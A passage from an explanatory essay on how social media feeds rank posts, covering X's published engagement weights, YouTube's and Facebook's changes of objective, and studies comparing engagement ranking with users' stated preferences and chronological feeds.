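0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5ᵏ

An author's first post therefore keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5%, the third about 44% and the fourth about 34%. Posts by strangers keep 75%. For example, if a favourite author's fourth post scores 0.30, it drops to about 0.103, while a stranger's post that scores 0.15 drops only to about 0.113. The rule about variety ranks the stranger's post higher, although the model predicted half as much weighted engagement from it.

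Engineers can also set a different weight for a particular group of posts. In the August code, a reply usually has a weight of 5, but this rises to 20 for original posts when the user and the author follow each other. The higher weight mainly helps friends' posts that the model predicts the user is likely to answer.

When X released the August code, a report had a weight of −234 and a like a weight of 0.5, which people misread as meaning that one report cancels 468 likes. The next day, the developers added a note explaining that the weights multiply predicted probabilities, not the number of likes or reports a post has received (Antipov, 2026, *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*). They also said that the average probability of a report is over a thousand times lower than that of a like. An average post therefore loses less than half as many points from predicted reports as it gains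 from predicted likes.

Rare actions need large weights to affect the ranking at all, so a reply weight ten times the like weight doesn't show that X values a reply ten times as much. But the ratio does determine what helps an author's post rank higher. With those weights, a one percentage point increase in the chance of a reply offsets a ten percentage point decrease in the chance of a like.

### The weights in Twitter's and X's code

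The table compares Twitter's 2023 weights, which it described in a file that accompanied the code, with those X released on 13 August 2026. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* gives the 2023 figures for likes, retweets and replies, and Partridge's *How the X (Twitter) algorithm works* (2026) gives those for negative feedback and reports. The 2026 figures come from Antipov, and JOPR's reading of the code supports those for likes, replies and reports.

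| Predicted action | Twitter, 2023 | X, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| Negative feedback short of a report | −74 | −31.2 to −58.8 |
| Report | −369 | −234 |

In 2023, Twitter gave its largest positive weight, 75, to a reply that the post's author then engaged with. Social Media Today lists several other actions that took some effort, including opening a conversation and staying for at least two minutes, which had a weight of 10. In August 2026, the largest weight for a common positive action was 20, for copying a post's link to share it elsewhere. Following the author had a weight of 4. Each predicted second spent looking at a post added 0.004, so 125 seconds added as much as a like predicted with certainty.

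Both versions favour actions that take more effort than a like, but by different amounts. The next table shows scores for the photo and the argument under these weights, counting a long comment as a reply and ignoring every other action. Its first row uses Twitter's original weights, under which a reply counted the same as 27 retweets, according to *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm* by CSMaP, a social media research centre at New York University. Twitter later halved that figure.

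| Weights | Like | Reply | Photo | Argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, 2023, first version | 0.5 | 27 | 0.370 | 1.105 |
| Twitter, 2023, revised | 0.5 | 13.5 | 0.235 | 0.565 |
| X, August 2026 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.150 | 0.225 |
| X, August 2026, mutual followers | 0.5 | 20 | 0.300 | 0.825 |

The argument always scores higher than the photo, but the ratio falls from three to one and a half. Among people who follow each other, it rises again to nearly three. Quoting the 2023 weights today would therefore exaggerate how strongly X favours replies in general, though not by much for replies between people who follow each other.

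The code also contains numbers that are easy to mistake for the main ranking model's weights. *Twitter's Recommendation Algorithm* quotes one reading of them in which a like boosts a post thirtyfold, a retweet boosts it twentyfold and a reply doesn't boost it at all. That order is almost the opposite of the one in the model's actual weights.

Published weights also go out of date. Social Media Today's *X Publishes AI-Powered Algorithm Code* notes that the company promised in 2023 to keep its code current and then didn't. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* reports that Elon Musk, who owns X, promised again in January 2026, this time with updates every four weeks. The May release still gave the formula without the weights, according to helloai's *X just open sourced its algorithm*.

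The weights seem to have changed several times since August. Mick, an X user who reads each release with the help of an AI model, reports in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that the weight of "not interested" went from −43.2 to −55.72 by late 2026. Mick describes this as a heavier penalty, but also reports that the weight of a like rose from 0.5 in August to 0.708. If both figures are right, the penalty has fallen relative to a like, from about 86 times its weight to about 79 times.

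Outsiders could not work out which posts a given person sees even from complete and current weights. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us* argues that data matter much more than code here, because two different algorithms trained on the same data will usually behave more alike than one algorithm trained on two different sets. The August release includes training code but only synthetic data. X also withheld the systems that use its Grok model to predict whether a post breaks the rules, saying that spammers could exploit them, according to Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*. In Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), researchers made a similar complaint about the January code.

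This secrecy makes some criticisms harder to establish than others. The formula and the weights are enough to show that X ranks mainly by predicted engagement, but researchers need to see what appears in real feeds to show that the ranking favours one political party or angry posts.

### How YouTube changed its objective

YouTube used to rank videos mainly by how likely people were to click on them. In 2012 it switched to watch time. Clicks fell at first, but in the long run more people kept coming back. One likely reason is that a misleading title gets a click from a viewer who leaves as soon as the video starts. According to the Partnership on AI, YouTube began adding measures of satisfaction around 2015, which a company can collect by surveying viewers.

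An example with made-up numbers shows why each change could matter.

| | Video with a misleading title | Long compilation | Short tutorial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a click | 12% | 5% | 8% |
| Minutes watched per click | 1 | 20 | 6 |
| Viewers who are satisfied | 10% | 40% | 90% |
| Clicks per 100 people shown it | 12 | 5 | 8 |
| Minutes per 100 people shown it | 12 | 100 | 48 |
| Satisfied viewers per 100 people shown it | 1.2 | 2 | 7.2 |

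Ranking by clicks puts the misleading video first, ranking by watch time puts the compilation first, and ranking by satisfaction puts the tutorial first. The same learning method could be used to optimise any of the three objectives.

Satisfaction is harder to use than watch time, because few viewers answer surveys. A company has to train a model on the answers it gets to predict what everyone else would have said. The people who answer may differ from those who don't, and what they say just after a video may not be what they think a week later. Survey answers are therefore another proxy, though the questions are at least about something close to the goal.

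YouTube has also changed its ranking in ways that would not result from optimising any measure of individual viewing. For example, it ranks sensationalist tabloid content lower and sources it considers authoritative higher.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In 2018 Facebook announced that its News Feed would give priority to interactions between friends and family. Facebook's internal name for the new measure was meaningful social interactions, or MSI. The stated aim was reasonable, because a conversation with a relative probably benefits most people more than watching a stranger's video, and comments are some evidence of conversation.

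The public knows about the weights mainly from leaked documents. According to the analyst Salem's summary of Wall Street Journal reporting, reshares and certain reactions counted for more than likes. Salem considers this risky because people share inflammatory posts widely, sometimes only to condemn them, while thousands may read a useful explanation without sharing it. The measure could therefore rise without any increase in the family conversations that Facebook said it wanted.

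In a 2019 analysis that was later leaked, a Facebook data scientist found that posts with low scores on the company's internal quality measure had significantly higher predicted engagement. Other internal analyses that year showed that "troll farms" ran a substantial share of the top pages and groups, mostly by reposting material that had already done well elsewhere. This tactic suits a system that ranks by engagement, because the copier already knows that people engage with the post.

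The finding about quality is hard to interpret because the leaked analysis doesn't make clear whether it covered all available posts or only those that users saw. If the ranking lowered the scores of poor posts, a poor post would need unusually high engagement to appear in anyone's feed. Poor posts would then be more engaging on average among the posts users saw, even if engagement and quality were unrelated among all posts, because the dull poor posts would have dropped out.

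These findings also do not show that the 2018 change caused the problem. False stories were already prominent among Facebook's popular election posts in 2016. To measure the effect of the new weights, researchers would need to compare similar users over the same period, some with the new weights and some with the old.

Over several years, Facebook repeatedly changed how much weight its ranking formula gave to emojis, videos and subject matter. *How Facebook Fills the Feed* summarises a Washington Post analysis of these changes, based on internal documents and interviews with employees. Facebook has also lowered the ranking of posts that beg for likes, headlines that withhold or exaggerate information, copied material and links to pages full of adverts. It later began asking users whether they would like to see more posts like the one in front of them. Using the answers reportedly improved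 several measures of quality, as well as retention, meaning how many people keep using the service.

### Why platforms rank by engagement

Companies care about engagement mostly because it helps with retention, which they usually track by counting daily active users. Retention also matters to their income because, as the Knight First Amendment Institute notes, session length, engagement and return visits all represent attention that they can sell to advertisers.

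A company can't easily rank posts by retention. If someone stops using an app in June, no record shows which of the thousands of posts they saw in May drove them away. A like or a reply comes within seconds and belongs to a particular post. For the same reason, individual teams often target short-term engagement. Executives would generally give up a good deal of engagement for more retention, as YouTube did with clicks in 2012.

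Experiments support the assumption that engagement ranking keeps people coming back. In companies' tests against chronological feeds, engagement ranking typically increases daily active use by 1% to 9% in the long run, and time spent on the service by at least 10%. When Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users chronological feeds for three months in 2020, they spent about 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram. Meta didn't report the effect on the number of daily users.

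Short tests can understate the effect of ranking, especially if they measure only time spent on the site. In a 2018 experiment, Facebook removed most of its ranking for some users. After ten days, their time on the site had fallen by only 3%, but the decline was still growing, and their engagement, measured by MSI, had already fallen by about 20%.

These experiments also do not capture some of the benefit to the company. When someone comments on a post, its author and other readers have more reason to return, even if they are not part of the test. A platform may therefore accept slightly lower retention among the people tested in exchange for more comments.

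Ranking a feed for retention instead of engagement fixes some problems but not others. Clickbait gets clicks but disappoints people, and Facebook found in experiments that showing less of it usually increased long-run retention. Abuse, nudity and extremely partisan posts, however, often increase both engagement and retention, so a platform that reduces them can lose users. Platforms do reduce them, sometimes on principle and sometimes because advertisers, regulators or their own employees object.

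None of this shows that people are glad they returned. Retention is also a proxy if the goal is to make users' lives better, because people may come back out of habit or because their friends are there. The newsletter Slow Boring makes a related objection to the common claim that feeds show people what they are "interested" in. A ranking model maximises whatever reward its developers have defined, and calling that reward "interest" makes it sound better than it is.

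### Why ranking suits machine learning

Feed ranking as a whole meets the engineers' tests for suitability, since hand-written rules would be inadequate, data are plentiful and most mistakes do little harm. Some parts of the process suit machine learning less well. If users like 5% of a million posts shown to them, the model has 50,000 likes to learn from. If reports are over a thousand times rarer than likes, it has fewer than 50 reports. Signals that could reveal unwelcome posts are therefore among the hardest to predict, though a large platform can collect many more examples. Mistakes in filtering also do more harm than mistakes in ranking. If a spam filter wrongly hides an author's posts from strangers, the author may lose most of their audience without knowing why.

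These are reasons to improve particular models or give authors a way to appeal, not to stop using machine learning to predict likes and replies, which it probably does far better than any hand-written formula could. If feeds serve people badly, the most likely cause is therefore the objective. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a Stanford-led study which found that X's ranking treats outrage as interest, something a model could do even if it predicted every reply correctly.

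## Whether engagement shows what people want

Defenders of engagement ranking reply that nobody forces people to click, comment or keep watching, so what they do is good evidence of what they want. Economists distinguish *revealed preferences*, which are inferred from behaviour, from *stated preferences*, which people report when asked. The defence relies on revealed preferences and has three premises.

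1. People choose what they engage with.
2. Their choices show what they prefer.
3. Giving people more of what they prefer serves them.

If all three hold, a feed that maximises engagement does roughly what its users want, and the objection about wrong objectives fails for social media. Economists usually trust behaviour more than survey answers, and they have some reason to. People can easily say in a survey that they like documentaries, and it makes them look good, but watching one takes an hour.

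### Three hard cases

*From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2021) gives three reasons why people engage with posts they don't value: anger, temptation, and the need to find out more. Each raises a different problem for the argument that engagement shows what people want.

Suppose a woman sees a politician's post, finds it infuriating and writes a reply. She chose to reply, so the first premise holds. But the feed had already shown her the post, and her choice was only between replying and letting it stand. Someone who puts out a kitchen fire prefers that to letting it burn, but doesn't want more fires. The ranking model uses her reply to decide what to show her next, and she may never have had a choice about what it shows her.

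A man who meant to be asleep by eleven watches videos until one. If each video starts automatically, it's doubtful that he chose to watch it. Even if he pressed play every time, he may have preferred an earlier night both before he started watching and after he finished. His behaviour shows what he wanted at half past twelve, but not his preference for going to bed earlier.

A reader sees a post claiming that a local bridge has closed, clicks on it to check, and finds that the claim is false. She had to click before she could know what the post was worth, so the click shows only that she expected to learn something. She may never want to see that account again, or she may be a journalist who wants to see every false rumour in town, and the click would look the same either way.

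A defender of engagement can accept all this and reasonably reply that it only has to be right on average, because errors that are equally common for all posts mostly leave the ranking intact. This defence fails if some kinds of post regularly get more engagement than their value to users justifies. The three cases suggest which kinds those might be, but not how common they are.

The third premise can fail even if the other two hold, though it is much less likely to fail for gardening videos than for political content. Someone may sincerely want to read nothing but mockery of the other political party, and still want it after careful thought. A feed that supplies it satisfies his preference but may leave him badly informed, and the people he votes against also have an interest in how well informed he is.

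### An impulsive self and a reflective self

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) model the bedtime case mathematically in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*. They compare a platform to the host of a party where a guest has absent-mindedly eaten a whole bowl of crisps. The host could conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, when the guest was hoping somebody would take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been right.

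In the model, a user looks at posts one at a time and has two selves. The impulsive self reacts first. If a post appeals to it, the user goes straight on to the next post without considering whether to stop. If the post doesn't appeal to it, the reflective self decides whether to stay. The model has four quantities:

- v is the average value of a post to the reflective self while it is still interested.
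- W is what the user's time would be worth elsewhere, per post.
- q is the probability, after each post, that the reflective self wants more.
- p is the probability that a post appeals to the impulsive self. Kleinberg and his co-authors call this "moreishness".

A session has two parts. While the reflective self is interested, it gains v − W from each post on average, and this lasts for an average of 1/(1 − q) posts. After that, posts are worth nothing to it, but the user keeps going for as long as each one appeals to the impulsive self. This adds an average of p/(1 − p) posts, each of which wastes time worth W. Therefore

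expected number of posts = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The reflective self knows roughly what a visit is worth and stays away if the expected benefit is negative. The table shows what happens as the platform makes its posts more moreish, with v = 1.5, W = 1 and q = 0.9.

| p | Posts before the user wants to stop | Posts after that | Total posts | Benefit |
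|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 4 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 5 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.9 | User stays away | | 0 | 0 |

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a platform can change only p, engagement always peaks exactly where the user's benefit reaches zero. If p rises any further, the user quits without warning, much as some of the heaviest users of social media suddenly delete their accounts. Until then, a company that tracked only session length would think things were going well.

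The company can't tell from session length which kind of change it has made. Suppose it makes its posts interesting for longer instead of more moreish, by raising q from 0.9 to about 0.933 while p stays at 0. Sessions again grow from 10 posts to 15, but the benefit rises from 5 to 7.5.

In the model, the platform tries to make its users happy but fails because it misreads their behaviour. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that a browser add-on written by a well-meaning outsider would have the same problem if it re-ranked the feed using only the user's past activity.

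Posts that leave people wanting more can also be good ones. If v rises with p, so that v = 1.5 + 0.4p, the benefit increases from 5 to 6 as p goes from 0 to 0.5. It then falls to zero when p is about 0.9 and sessions last nearly 19 posts. As in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's recommender example, some optimisation helps, but more undoes the gain.

Longer sessions can be worse even for someone with no impulsive self. With p at 0, lowering v from 1.5 to 1.2 and raising q from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the session to 20 posts but cuts the benefit from 5 to 4. A story padded out to 20 posts might have this effect.

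The model probably understates the possible harm. Because its users correctly estimate what a visit is worth, on average they are never worse off than if they had stayed away. Real people can misjudge the value of a visit for years. The model also leaves out habit, because it assumes that past use doesn't change how much a person enjoys the next visit. Its most debatable assumption is the philosophical one that the reflective self's preferences are the person's real ones and the impulsive self only interferes with them.

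### Working backwards from behaviour to value

In a 2024 paper with Jens Ludwig, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan named the general difficulty the *inversion problem*. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (Lerman, 2026) summarises it as the need for an algorithm to infer a hidden mental state from behaviour that reflects it imperfectly. Predicting the behaviour itself is easier, since a model can forecast replies accurately without distinguishing grateful replies from furious ones.

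Lerman argues that the data favour impulsive reactions because they are more frequent and more consistent than considered ones, and so easier to predict. This is plausible, but it is an argument from psychology rather than a measurement of what any feed has learned.

Milli, Belli and Hardt proposed a way to infer what users value from what they do. They treat whether a user values an item as a hidden yes-or-no fact, and estimate the probability of "yes" given everything the user did. For this they need one action whose meaning they already know, which they call an *anchor*. On Twitter they chose the "See less often" button and assumed that nobody presses it on a tweet they value.

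An anchor lets the researchers estimate how many viewers valued a tweet without asking any of them. As a simplified example, suppose 2% of people who don't value a tweet press the button, and nobody else does. If 0.7% of the people who watched a video press it, then 0.7/2, or 35%, of those viewers didn't value the tweet, and 65% did.

They applied a fuller version of the method to three days of data on notifications sent by Twitter's machine learning system, assuming that users value half of the notifications.

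| What the user did | Estimated chance that they valued the tweet |
|---|---|
| Clicked on the notification | 65% |
| Watched the video | 77% |
| Followed a link | 84% |
| Replied | 93% |
| Looked at the tweet for over 12 seconds | 95% |

An earlier version of their model gave a click only 32%, as if clicking were a sign of dislike. The cause was the same as in the bridge example. People often opened a tweet to find out what it was, and only then pressed "See less often". Allowing for this raised the estimate to 65%. The method can also interpret combinations of actions, which a weighted sum like X's can't. Spending a long time in the app was strong evidence of value if the notification had brought the user there (91%), but not if the user was already in the app (64%).

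The figure for replies is hard to believe for political tweets. Someone who enjoys a fight, or feels a duty to correct a falsehood, may reply angrily and never press "See less often". The method would then tend to count the tweet as one they valued. The estimates also depend on the crude assumption that users valued none of the notifications Twitter sent at random and half of those its algorithm chose. Milli, Belli and Hardt say researchers should check such estimates against surveys, among other evidence. They warn that even a "favourite" is ambiguous, because people use it to bookmark a tweet or to end a conversation politely.

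### What Twitter users said about their own feeds

Milli and a different group of researchers later asked users directly, recruiting 806 American Twitter users in February 2023 for *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025). A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants rated these tweets in random order. They said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one, what emotions its author expressed and how it made them feel. For political tweets, they also rated how partisan and hostile the tweet was, and how it changed their view of each side.

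The table shows how the engagement feed differed from the chronological one, in standard deviations, a measure of how much the ratings vary. If ratings follow a bell curve, an increase of 0.24 standard deviations moves an average tweet from the 50th percentile to about the 59th.

| Outcome | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
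| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 | – |
| Partisanship | – | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | – | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of the other political side | – | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The last row is the most direct test of the second premise. Across all tweets, people preferred what the engagement ranking picked to what a chronological feed showed, so engagement gives a platform some information about what its users want. But the preference was tiny, even though Twitter's system had a huge record of behaviour to draw on and a chronological feed makes no attempt to guess what anyone likes. Yet Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) found in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* that switching people from a chronological feed to X's ranked one raises their engagement.

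For political tweets, the ranking did worse than no ranking. The averaging defence doesn't cover this kind of regular error, because it affects one type of post much more than others. The result also weakens the defence that people follow angry accounts because they like anger, and that the ranking merely finds the angriest examples. If that were the full explanation, people should have said they wanted the political tweets the ranking picked.

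The participants were crowd workers willing to install an extension, and they were not typical Twitter users: 56% were Democrats, and 53% were aged 18 to 34. Rating twenty tweets one after another is also unlike scrolling past them. The study captured a single moment, so it can't show whether the ranking changed what people wrote or whom they followed. If people had already learned to write angrier tweets because the ranking rewarded them, the chronological feed would contain those tweets too, and the comparison would understate the ranking's effect.

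### What happens when toxic posts disappear

Another way to test the defence is to remove a type of post and see whether people use the site less. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues did this in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (2025). In a six-week field experiment, their browser extension hid toxic posts and comments from randomly chosen users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. Those users spent less time on the sites and saw fewer adverts, and what they wrote became less toxic.

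Because the researchers chose at random whose toxic content to hide, the experiment shows that toxicity causes some engagement. It doesn't show whether people were better off. The drop in use fits both the revealed-preference view, that users lost something they liked and sensibly went elsewhere, and the two-selves model, that they stopped scrolling sooner because fewer posts hooked them. The researchers therefore ran a separate survey experiment, which suggested that toxicity arouses curiosity and that engagement and welfare need not move together. Curiosity would make this similar to the case of the bridge, where a person has to look at something before deciding whether it was worth seeing.

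Showing people less hostility doesn't always reduce engagement. Milli and colleagues cite a study by Piccardi and others in which moving very hostile political posts further down people's Twitter feeds did not reduce how much they liked and shared posts. The two results are compatible because the studies dealt with different content and measured different kinds of engagement. Likes might well stay the same while time on the site falls.

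### Users' values and the posts X promotes

In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared people's feeds with their broader commitments. They recruited 715 American users of X in September and October 2024, matched to the population by ethnicity, gender and party. They scored each participant's values on a standard list of 19 from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, which includes caring, tradition and the security of society. A language model trained on human judgements then identified the values expressed in posts from the accounts that participants followed. The researchers could then work out which values made a post from a followed account more likely to appear in the participant's For You feed.

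The study measured agreement with a rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists put the 19 values in the same order, −1 if the orders are opposite, and 0 if they are unrelated. The values in posts from followed accounts had a moderate correlation of 0.30 with participants' own values, while the values that the ranking promoted had a weak correlation of −0.15. The feed was therefore far from the reverse of what participants believed in. But they had chosen accounts that suited their values, and the ranking tended to select the posts from those accounts that suited their values less.

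| Correlation with users' stated values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values the ranking promoted | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| The same, in a replication | −0.20 | +0.04 |
| Posts users liked | +0.25 | +0.22 |
| Posts users reposted | +0.41 | +0.28 |
| Posts users replied to | −0.07 | +0.06 |

The gap between the parties appeared again in the replication, but the small negative correlation for Republicans became a small positive one. The safest conclusion is that the ranking promoted values that conflicted with those of Democrats and were roughly unrelated to those of Republicans. Participants from both parties thought the feed matched their values better than it did.

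Epstein and colleagues suggest that replies explain much of the mismatch. People like and repost what they agree with, but they also reply to argue. Under the weights Twitter published in 2023, a predicted reply counted 27 times as much as a predicted like. People's arguments would therefore strongly influence the ranking, which would show them more to argue with and so produce more replies. On this account, Democrats fare worse because more of the popular posts on X express values that Republicans hold, so Democrats have more to argue with.

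There is much less evidence for this explanation than for the mismatch. It comes from 961 likes, reposts and replies by 149 people over 24 hours. Only about 65 of these (6.8%) were replies. Replies also had almost no correlation with users' values, so many of them were probably friendly. The researchers say the mechanism still needs to be tested in an experiment.

Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, has, however, confirmed part of it. In 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), he says the reply predictor was the largest cause of people seeing "ragebait", or posts designed to anger them. He says X knew that angry replies led to more such posts, and that in July 2026 it multiplied the weight of predicted replies to friends' posts by 15, which cut ragebait to about a tenth of its previous level. The code X released in August shows a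 smaller increase, from 5 to 20, and no outsider has confirmed the effect. If Bier is right, the study describes an older version of the feed, and X fixed much of the problem by changing a weight.

### Why stated preferences are unreliable too

All of this evidence uses what people say to judge what they do, but people may claim to care about others on a questionnaire because it sounds good. The ranking that Epstein and colleagues studied demoted posts about caring and dependability and promoted posts about tradition, security and obeying rules. If participants overstated how much they value caring, some of the mismatch came from the questionnaire. Overstatement would not easily explain the high correlations for likes and reposts, though, since people also tended to share posts that fitted the values they claimed.

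Survey answers are also scarce, but they contain information that engagement lacks. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop of 18 experts from seven large platforms, who agreed that using surveys in ranking can improve retention. If the answers were only flattering self-descriptions, ranking by them would be unlikely to bring people back more often.

A more serious worry is that people may sincerely want to see only their own side. Milli and colleagues tested this by re-ranking the tweets they had collected. They scored each tweet 1 if the reader wanted to see such tweets, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, and kept the ten highest-scoring. The new feed contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than the engagement feed, and more happiness. But partisanship fell almost entirely because the new feed removed tweets by the reader's political opponents. The feed contained less hostility towards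 the reader's own side, but about as much towards the other side. It also did not significantly improve readers' opinions of either side compared with the engagement feed.

The researchers had not planned this analysis, and they had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, half of which Twitter had selected for engagement. Participants might have welcomed polite posts from the other side if there had been more of them. In a variant, when two tweets had the same score, the researchers chose the less hostile one. This greatly reduced hostility without increasing the share of tweets from the reader's own side.

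Stated preferences don't always narrow what people see. Agan and others found that on Facebook, ranking by engagement showed people more posts from their own racial or religious group, and ranking by stated preference showed them fewer. Milli and colleagues think people may favour their own race or religion mostly on impulse but favour their own party deliberately. If so, asking people to reflect would reduce their bias towards their own race or religion but not towards their own party.

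Epstein told 404 Media that feeds ranked by values could become echo chambers, which he called "a very scary and dark reality", though he suspects that many people want to see a range of views. Michael Bernstein, the study's senior author, told Stanford HAI that feeds should favour neither confrontation nor constant agreement. That is a sensible aim, but it requires someone to judge what is good for public debate, beyond what users say they want.

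### Which preference counts

When a person does one thing and says they want another, more data doesn't settle which is the true preference. Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, compared actual and ideal preferences in an experiment. They asked 898 people how much they actually wanted to read various news articles, and how much they would ideally want to. They trained one model to predict each answer, then recommended one article to each of 6,488 new participants. For 2,504 of those who received a personalised recommendation, the two models picked different articles. For example, the "actual" model was more likely to suggest a celebrity paternity scandal, and the "ideal" model an article of personal finance tips.

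| Response | "Actual" pick | "Ideal" pick |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed it (out of 7) | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

Participants also said they would pay about a fifth more for the service that followed their ideals. The paper's title says that recommendations based on users' ideals make them "better off", but participants enjoyed these recommendations less, and enjoyment is part of what makes a life go well. The measure of being better off is also similar to the measure of ideal preference. People who think they ought to read about personal finance will probably say that reading about it did them good, even if they never open a savings account.

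One way to judge what people want is to count only their behaviour. This avoids having someone else decide what is good for them, but it implies that a man who stays up until one, later than he intended, got what he wanted. Kleinberg and colleagues instead count only what people want on reflection. This recognises that the man wanted to go to bed earlier, but people on reflection can also be prim, or plan more self-improvement than they would enjoy. A feed that always followed those preferences could leave too little room for fun.

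A better test may be what people choose in advance, once they have tried both options. Someone who sets a time limit on an app in the afternoon, hits it at night and keeps it the next day has shown a preference about their own impulses. The choice is an action rather than just a claim, and it isn't a reaction to whatever is on the screen. This test would still miss people who never find the setting. But such choices could greatly change what people see, since Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* that ranking posts by the values users select produces an order almost unrelated to the engagement order.

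Platforms can correct many of these failures without deciding whether impulsive or reflective preferences should count. The woman who replied angrily to the politician may not have wanted such posts either on impulse or on reflection, in which case the ranking system wrongly treated her reply as a sign that she did. Platforms can correct that error by asking people about the posts they argue with, or by giving such replies less weight. They need to choose between the two preferences only when the person did want the post at the time, as the man watching videos at half past twelve did.

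## Feeds without machine learning, and feeds with another objective

Some researchers have tested ranked feeds by replacing learned ranking with a chronological feed, and others by keeping machine learning but changing what it ranks for. A chronological feed removes both machine learning and the engagement objective, so researchers need feeds with a new objective to tell which of the two matters.

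### Chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram

In the Meta experiment mentioned earlier, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) randomly moved some consenting Facebook and Instagram users from ranked feeds to chronological ones during the 2020 American election. Those users spent less time on both platforms.

The new feeds also showed people more political content and more untrustworthy content on both platforms, according to the paper *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*. On Facebook, though, people saw less content that was uncivil or contained slurs. Meta's ranking had apparently been hiding some untrustworthy content, so switching it off removed that protection along with the engagement objective.

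According to Gauthier and colleagues' summary, the experiment had no detectable effect on political attitudes or polarisation. The order of posts may do little to change adults' political views, or three months without ranking may not have been enough to undo the effects of participants' years on ranked feeds.

### Switching X's ranking on and off

Gauthier and colleagues could tell these explanations apart at least partly because X let users choose between a ranked tab and a chronological one. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned American users to one of the two tabs and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 who finished, about three-quarters had been using the ranked feed, X's default, and the rest had been using the chronological one. The experiment therefore measured the effects of switching ranking on and of switching it off.

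| Outcome | Stayed chronological | Switched ranking on | Stayed ranked | Switched ranking off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% | 80.5% | 78.9% |
| Calls the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Does not view Ukraine's president positively | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Follows a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

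Switching ranking on had a statistically significant effect on all four outcomes, while switching it off had no significant effect on any of them. On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, people who switched it on moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Those who switched it off moved by 0.02, which could easily be chance. Neither switch changed people's well-being or their affective polarisation, which is the difference between how warmly they feel towards their own political side and towards the other.

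Some participants installed a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts from each feed. News organisations wrote 27% of the posts in the chronological feeds but 11% in the ranked feeds. Ranking raised the share from political activists from 22% to 27%, and the share from entertainment accounts from 42% to 52%. It also raised the share of conservative posts from 14.6% to 17.1%, a larger increase than for liberal posts, which went from 32.0% to 33.0%.

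X's ranking slightly increased the amount of political content, while Meta's had reduced it. Both companies used machine learning, so the difference must come from what each company ranked for, what its users posted, or how they behaved. The experiment can't show why X's ranking favoured conservative posts. Those posts may have drawn more engagement, or the company may have favoured them in some other way. Gauthier and colleagues cite an earlier study that found Twitter's ranking favoured right-wing content before Elon Musk bought the company.

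### Why switching ranking off doesn't undo its effects

The most likely explanation for the one-sided result is that ranking changes whom people follow. Users may start following accounts that the ranked feed recommends, and if they later switch to the chronological feed, they still see posts from those accounts.

Gauthier and colleagues checked this by looking at the chronological feeds that participants had, or would have had, at the end of the experiment. Among people who began on the chronological feed, seven weeks of ranking raised the share of posts from conservative accounts by 9 percentage points, which they describe as a 60% increase. That implies a rise from about 15% to about 24%. Switching ranking off had no such effect, since people kept following the same accounts. The table also fits this explanation. After seven weeks, people new to the ranked feed held much the same view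 of Ukraine's president as people who had used it all along.

After someone has used a ranked feed for years, even their chronological feed is partly a product of machine learning, because past recommendations helped to choose the accounts in it. The Meta experiment may therefore have understated the long-run effects of ranking. This lasting influence is also a problem for laws that protect users by letting them switch ranking off.

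Another possible explanation is that people have to choose X's chronological feed, and those who had done so were older, better educated and more likely to use X for news. The results held after the researchers adjusted for differences like these, but they could not adjust for traits they had not measured, such as a wish for control, which might also affect how a person reacts to ranking. The shift in views seems to have occurred mostly among Republicans and independents, though the sample was too small to test this reliably.

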